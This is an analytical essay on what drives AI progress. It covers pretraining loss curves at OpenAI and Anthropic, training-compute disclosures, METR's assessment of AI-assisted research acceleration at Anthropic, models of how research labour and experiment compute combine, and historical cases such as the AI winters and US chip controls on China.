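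### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5. For years, each new generation of leading models had used more training compute than the last.

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that training compute fell because OpenAI could gain more by adding post-training to a smaller model than by repeating a very large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning was new and still used little compute relative to pretraining, so even a large increase added little to the total. Applying it at the same intensity to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and time, and OpenAI faced strong competition. Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary, since post-training would soon use so much compute that expanding it further would add substantially to the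 total.

The comparison shows that a better method can outweigh a larger training run. It also limits what we can conclude from the study by Mertens and colleagues, which attributed most progress at the frontier to compute. The study's main comparison ended with GPT-4.5 and left out ten reasoning models. However, GPT-5's training compute doesn't include the compute OpenAI used in experiments to learn how to train reasoning models, or the extra compute GPT-5 uses when it reasons before answering. Research and experiment compute both helped make the smaller run sufficient.

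### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's report on the analysis, the speed-up could be anywhere from 4 to 10 times, and capability scores sped up much less.

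More reinforcement learning can't directly explain this change, because OpenAI measures the loss before that stage of training. There are several other possible explanations.

OpenAI may have put years of delayed progress into a few models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining over the previous two years. Once its engineers had solved these problems, they could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that earlier models had not used. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time for one or more larger training runs.

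In that case, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than the slope since February. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, not quite twice the earlier rate. gw does not claim this account is certain, but argues that other explanations have to improve on it. In this account, both inputs mattered, since the research made the larger runs worthwhile and those runs showed the research's effects.

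AI assistance could also have sped up the research itself. The loss data can't distinguish this from the first explanation, because in both cases better methods reach the models at about the same time. Records of when researchers made each discovery would help tell the two apart. If most of the discoveries dated from 2024 and early 2025, AI assistance would probably have played a small part.

The measurements may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and hide some earlier progress. It would not by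 itself produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

The test text is also all code. Raschka lists choosing how much code to include in the training data among the routine decisions that improve pretraining. A developer that increased the share of code could lower its model's loss more on this test than on ordinary text. The model would be better at predicting code, but the test result would overstate its general improvement.

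Even a perfectly reliable loss curve would not show how much effective compute had grown. If loss follows the kind of curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, L − E = A × T⁻ᵃ, with T as effective compute, then the growth implied by a fall from 0.904 to 0.761 is

((0.904 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/a)

OpenAI's data do not determine E, the unavoidable loss, for this code, so the next table uses two assumed values. It also uses two measured values of a, one from Gundlach and colleagues and one from DeepMind's 2022 study.

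| Exponent a | If E is 0 | If E is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 6× | 110× |
| 0.154 | 3× | 17× |

Both exponents come from experiments on other text, so the results are only illustrative. The same fall in loss could reflect a modest improvement or an enormous one. Growth in effective compute also comes from both training compute and software progress, and separating them requires the FLOP figures that Raschka asked for.

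### Anthropic's losses and capability scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on development. The losses and capability scores below come from 机器之心, and the scores again use Anthropic's internal index. 机器之心 dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, came in November.

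| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
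| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss values cannot be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

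The two companies' loss curves do differ in shape. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.021 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by about 0.042 a year until the unreleased model of November 2026. Its rate doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Anthropic's speed-up also depends on the unreleased models. Among released models alone, its loss fell by 0.022 a year after April 2026, almost the same rate as before.

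Including unreleased models can make a curve look artificially steep, because released models are plotted at their release dates, which may be months after training ended, while unreleased models are plotted as soon as they exist. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August but didn't release one with a similar loss until November. Plotting all models by the date their training ended would remove this distortion.

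Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but their capability scores differ by more than 10 points. As with GPT-4o and o1, the gain must have come after pretraining. The capability index has weaknesses, though. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so scores from different versions of the index should not be mixed.

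### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification by McCandlish that the 10²⁶ FLOP limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

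The word "most" allows for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI companies' computing power, argues that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an Opus 4.x model, and now considers a figure about a quarter of that.

An error of that size would affect many statistical studies of software progress. If a study overestimates the newest models' training compute fourfold but has the right figures for older models, it underestimates the total reduction in compute from better software by the same factor. McCandlish says that people often overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models. The disclosure is therefore a reason to raise some estimates of software progress, unless the studies overestimated older models' compute by just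 as much.

Slower growth in training compute also increases software's share of the credit for progress. With software progress of 10× a year, software's share on a log scale rises from the earlier 59% to 77% if training compute doubles each year instead of growing fivefold. The doubling is an illustration, because an upper limit on recent runs doesn't give a growth rate. Still, Kaplan's judgement could be right for Anthropic without applying to companies whose training runs grew faster.

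If Kaplan uses "algorithmic progress" as broadly as many researchers do, the claim also includes better training data. Some of an apparently efficient model's performance may also come from a larger model. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 might have been partly distilled from Mythos, whose compute would not be counted in the smaller model's total.

A FLOP count also isn't enough to work out how much chip time a training run took, because it doesn't include the precision of the numbers used. The same chips perform fewer FLOP in a given time when the numbers are more precise, and Nesov's revised estimate depends partly on the precision the company used.

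Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心's summary of the argument, developers need it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and carry out reinforcement learning. This is consistent with algorithms having driven most of the progress, because researchers use compute to find the methods that improve the finished model. If a company halved its experiment compute, its next training run could be just as large, but it might have fewer improvements to use.

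Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if nothing restricted the pace of its research. Kaplan can see unpublished methods, but the forecast has not been tested against a rival that combines equally good methods with much larger runs.

### Google DeepMind's different explanation

Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article by the technology news site Decrypt. The article also reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

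In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The term means that AI systems help build their successors. Both statements can be true, because AI assistance might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. He may also have been using the term loosely for any use of AI in development, or describing gains made since October.

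Google DeepMind's October account also conflicts less with Kaplan's than it seems to, because Kaplan was explaining several years of growth, while Google DeepMind was explaining why one model did better than expected. Suppose software progress contributes a factor of 10 every year, and training compute grows twofold one year and eightfold the next. The second year is above trend by a factor of four, entirely because of compute, but software still accounts for 53% of that year's growth on a log scale.

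The contributions of compute, data and research may also differ between companies. Google DeepMind could have scaled up its training runs while Anthropic relied more on better methods. OpenAI has done both at different times, using a very large run for GPT-4.5 and a smaller one for GPT-5.

All three companies chose what to release, and two of them were arguing for a policy at the time. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on loss. Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 for rules on large developers to apply at a lower compute threshold, and its small training runs support the argument that the existing threshold misses capable models. This does not make the figures false, and publishing them gave rivals useful information. But a company can disclose a loss curve without the amount of compute used, or a limit on compute without saying how close each model came to it.

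Outside checks could reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If these evaluators could publish the loss, training compute and completion date of every large model, including abandoned ones, outsiders could at least estimate how much of each fall in loss came from larger runs.

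## Staff, AI assistance and computing power as inputs to research

If better methods drove most of the recent growth in capabilities, as Kaplan writes, that still leaves open which research inputs produced those methods. AI research needs labour, which now includes work by AI systems as well as by people, and compute for experiments to find out which ideas work. Discoveries could speed up because a company hired more researchers, gave them better AI assistants or set aside more chips for experiments.

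### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

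Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

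The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The team says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying these details could help other developers speed up. Halfway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the review team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

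Anthropic also had mixed incentives. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress might appeal to investors, but it also counts towards a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

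Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly on this point. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. The evaluators calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

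### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, this means that without AI assistance Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

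Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and such self-estimates can be wrong. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

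Random assignment gives better evidence about labour than opinions do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same task, speeding up a script for further training of a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. This was a pilot with a single engineering task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it.

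AI mostly contributes to research by helping people. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

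Many informed observers had expected a smaller effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI was speeding up engineering at a leading company 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only about 1.15-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates of the effect on progress are lower than those for labour because progress also depends on other inputs.

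### A formula for labour and experiment compute

Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for how the two inputs to research combine:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents are rough, and they add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Changing only one input has a smaller effect:

| Change | Calculation | Pace afterwards |
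|---|---|---|
| Half the labour | 0.5^0.55 | 68% |
| Half the experiment compute | 0.5^0.45 | 73% |
| Half of both | 0.5^1 | 50% |
| Twice the labour | 2^0.55 | 146% |
| Twice the experiment compute | 2^0.45 | 137% |

To double the pace by increasing only one input, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour or about 4.7 times as much experiment compute.

"Labour" in this formula is closer to working speed than to headcount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI help worth as much to the company as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, from meetings to coding, without AI. Having four times as many employees would usually achieve less, because they have to coordinate and may duplicate work. Losing half the staff should likewise do less harm than halving everyone's working speed,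 so the 68% probably overstates the damage.

The formula also covers only software progress, while capabilities depend on training compute too. In the earlier example, software improves 10× a year and training compute grows 5×, so software accounts for 59% of the growth. Halving labour would then reduce total progress by about 19%. The median researcher in the 2022 survey gave a similar figure, 25%, though the survey asked about a whole decade.

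These are immediate effects. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and companies have kept up the pace partly by adding staff and compute. After a one-time cut in these inputs, researchers would use up the easier discoveries more slowly. If the inputs then grew as before, the pace would gradually recover, and the lasting effect would be a delay.

Cotra uses the same kind of model to work backwards from METR's result to the increase in labour it implies. If capabilities are improving twice as fast and training compute is growing at its old rate, software must be progressing more than twice as fast as before. If software accounted for 59% of the earlier growth, the speed-up is about 2.7-fold, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents, so labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. That is a four- to nine-fold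 increase, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Greenblatt's exponents give about six-fold. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten-fold, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier discoveries.

That is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, but Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic had instead increased experiment compute in step with AI assistance, a rise of about 2.7 times in each would have been enough, before adjusting for discoveries getting harder. Estimates of how much AI helps researchers therefore depend on how much experiment compute those researchers had.

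### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did increase experiment compute, and that METR's 80% figure therefore overstates AI's contribution. When researchers produce more ideas, each additional chip for testing them becomes more valuable. Under Greenblatt's formula, if each additional chip costs the same, the most profitable amount of experiment compute is proportional to labour, so a company whose researchers become twice as productive should also double its experiment compute.

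If both inputs rise by the same factor, their exponents divide the credit 55 to 45. Tadepalli applies this to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the result:

| Cause of the speed-up | METR | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | about 80% | 44% |
| More experiment compute | not separated | 36% |
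| Other or unexplained | about 20% | 20% |

Nothing METR published contradicts this. The evaluators ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. They expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more. One researcher told them that the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

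Tadepalli considers several objections:

- Extra chips may become more expensive. Anthropic has to buy them or take them away from training and from customers. But AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Under that assumption, a company whose researchers became four times as productive would increase experiment compute only 1.5-fold.
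- Anthropic may have been slow to move compute. To give AI 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that thinks about compute constantly.
- Labour may matter more than the formula assumes. An exponent of 0.9 would rescue METR's figure. But by Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend less on staff than on compute for research and development, which suggests that labour's exponent is below 0.55, if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes.

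The main weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a rational company would do. A few years of figures for Anthropic's actual experiment compute would be far better evidence. The formula could also be wrong, although Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that exact equation.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI assistants to write the code for more experiments, Anthropic might have had little use for the extra chips. Removing the AI would then also have removed much of the benefit of the chips, and 80% could be a fair estimate of the loss. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. But Anthropic would also have lost part of the speed-up if it had kept the AI and held experiment compute to its old path, because some of the gain needed both inputs, as in the earlier example of compute and a new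 method. For policies that limit experiment compute, the relevant question is how much of the speed-up would be lost without the extra compute.

### Later reasoning training as the cause

nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, AI assistance contributed little to the faster progress. If reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled the pace, the leading companies would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about twofold, at different times. The simplest explanation is that both speed-ups had the same cause.

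METR partly anticipated this objection. It attributed much of the change in late 2025 to factors other than AI, and warned that an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic could make the later increase look larger. Its 80% figure refers to October 2026. Cotra also distinguishes what started the speed-up from what keeps it going, and notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

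However, sustained progress doesn't settle the dispute. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace also stayed roughly steady after 2024, so reasoning training may be able to sustain such a pace for a long time. Ruling out faster growth in total training compute doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. The evaluators saw internal data on training compute for each stage, so they may have had an answer they could not publish.

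Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos model, with the same yearly rate before and after it. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commentator who replotted the data, prefers a mixed explanation in which Mythos brought a substantial jump and scores then rose 1.63 times as fast as before it. This would still be an acceleration, but smaller than 1.9×.

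The replotting also shows that there are few independent models. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks they are versions of the same pretrained models as the public ones, in which case they add little information about the trend.

Progress over the next year or two should help distinguish the explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep increasing as its assistants improve. If the cause was adopting reinforcement learning, the pace should level off, or fall once reinforcement learning uses a large part of the company's compute.

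### How easily labour and compute replace each other

Greenblatt's formula assumes that a company can always make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other. Other models don't. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With the same weights as before, a more general formula is:

pace = (0.55 × labour^s + 0.45 × compute^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

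Labour and compute are measured relative to their present levels, so both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Greenblatt's. The inputs substitute for each other easily when σ is above 1 and poorly when it is below 1. When σ is 0, the scarcer input determines the pace, and adding more of the other has no effect.

| Elasticity σ | Half the labour | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute | Ten times the labour |
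|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1× |
| 0.5 | 65% | 69% | 20% | 2.0× |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 68% | 73% | 35% | 3.5× |
| 2.58 | 71% | 76% | 51% | 5.1× |

Halving an input has a similar effect in most rows, so an error in σ matters little for small changes in inputs, but it matters a great deal for large ones. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise the pace above about 2.2 times the present one, because researchers would run out of compute for tests. There is no such ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

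Better researchers can plausibly save compute by designing experiments more carefully and choosing the most informative ones. But compute may still limit progress, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and some ideas work only at large scale.

The 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who tried to measure σ from companies' behaviour. They collected estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs probably replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted:

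ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gave 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, and such experiments cost more as the models grow. They replaced research compute with the number of these experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding labour would not help without more experiments.

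The two results support opposite forecasts. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, if σ is above 1, AI systems that can replace human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without more chips. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as methods improve, even with a fixed amount of research, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the second version, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts nearly the same numbers on both sides of the equation, so the second version's close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is little reason to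 prefer it. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Because this would be expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate gains combined, the inputs would be poor substitutes.

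A bottleneck can also appear within labour. GovAI divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. Faster coding then helps less and less as people spend their time on whatever AI can't do. In this model, better AI makes each unit of compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that need a person. The model doesn't include a separate limit on experiment compute, so it could overstate how much AI labour alone would advance research.

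### How companies divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute. They took this ratio from a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. At that ratio, experiments would have taken about a quarter of the two combined. The ratio leaves out the compute that serves customers, and "training" may include large runs that never led to a product.

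The ratio may be very different now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. If training used 40% of that speed, 1.7 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days. Anthropic had significantly less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could perform the same training in about 17 days.

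Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Unless Anthropic does a great many runs of this size, or a few much larger ones, its final training runs probably use only a small part of its annual computing power. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models it never releases. Counting only the FLOP used to train released models would miss most of the compute behind them.

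Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in September 2026 and warned that the numbers would shift if companies coordinated to slow down. Outsiders would need the same figures for several dates to test Tadepalli's argument, which is about whether experiment compute grew faster once AI assistants improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite spending estimates that Denain and Wu (2026) made from several companies' public filings. But spending is hard to convert into research effort, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. If a company kept its spending on compute and on researchers the same for two years, it would get much more computation in the second year but employ about the same number of researchers.

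## AI winters, chip export controls and voluntary pauses

Formulas predict how much a shortage of labour or compute would slow research, and a few real shortages offer a rough check on those predictions. Funders cut support for AI research in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now known as AI winters. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their largest training runs.

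| Case | What fell | What continued | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters | Funding for researchers | Progress in chips, and research in other places | Funders made the cuts because progress had already disappointed them |
| Chip controls on China | Access to advanced chips | Chinese research, and access to American models | Many chips still reached China, and nobody knows how its companies would have done without the controls |
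| Pauses in 2026 | Frontier training | Smaller experiments and commercial products | The pauses were very short |

### The AI winters

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to connect them. He argued that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem, so methods that solve small puzzles fail on realistic ones. The council reduced its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, DARPA cut its support for open-ended AI projects in the mid-1970s, after Congress pressed the military to fund research with a clear military use.

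The second winter began around 1987. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, which apply large sets of hand-written rules, and on specialised computers to run them. The rules proved expensive to maintain, and ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the specialised computers. DARPA also cut funding for this kind of AI under a new head of its computing office.

Historians disagree about how severe the first winter was. Thomas Haigh argues in *Communications of the ACM* that the field as a whole kept growing through the 1970s. Jon Agar traces Lighthill's criticisms to a belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. He also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start.

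Researchers at Edinburgh had to wind down their work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a pile of parts, and large-scale British funding returned only in 1983. But some researchers continued their work abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, whose team later built AlexNet, took a doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and went to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

Many of the methods behind later successes still appeared during the AI winters. IBM funded its own speech group throughout the 1970s. Researchers combined backpropagation with convolutional networks in 1989, and others published the LSTM in 1997. Funding cuts hit rule-based AI hardest, and neural networks later overtook it.

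A rough calculation suggests that image recognition would have had to wait for faster hardware in any case. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of the late 1980s, could perform at most about 1.9 × 10⁹ FLOP a second, so it would have needed about eight years for the training. With the 44-fold saving in compute that Hernandez and Brown measured by 2019, it would have needed about two months. A much larger research effort might therefore have made up for some of the missing hardware, but it could not easily have supplied the 1.2 million labelled pictures that AlexNet learned from, because those came from the web.

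The AI winters suggest that cutting research delays progress only modestly when chips and data are still far from sufficient, but they are a poor guide to periods when both are plentiful. Graphics chips became able to run neural networks between 2004 and 2006, and researchers took another six to eight years to produce AlexNet. Chips also became faster over those years, but a shortage of researchers would probably have mattered more then than in 1975.

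### US limits on chips for China

The chip controls limited Chinese companies' access to compute. These companies could no longer freely buy the best American chips, but they could still hire researchers, collect data and read published papers.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US required licences for chips above set limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections between chips. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted chipmaking equipment |
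| October 2023 | The US dropped the connection-speed test, which brought in the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections |
| December 2024 | The US restricted the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | The US required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the 2023 rules, but agreed to resume sales that summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 |
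| November 2026 | The US said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips |

The controls' effect on Chinese companies' access to compute therefore varied over time, and its size is unknown. For a year after October 2022, these companies could legally buy H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s for most AI training. They could also keep using chips they already owned. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

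### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used roughly 11 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability.

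Several of DeepSeek's methods saved memory or chip time:

- Multi-head latent attention compresses the information the model stores about earlier tokens.
- Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, which H800s process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.
- The engineers scheduled calculations so that chips kept working while data moved between them, which partly made up for the H800's slower connections.

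To make R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3 model, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Its method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. This avoids training a second large model to judge how good each answer is.

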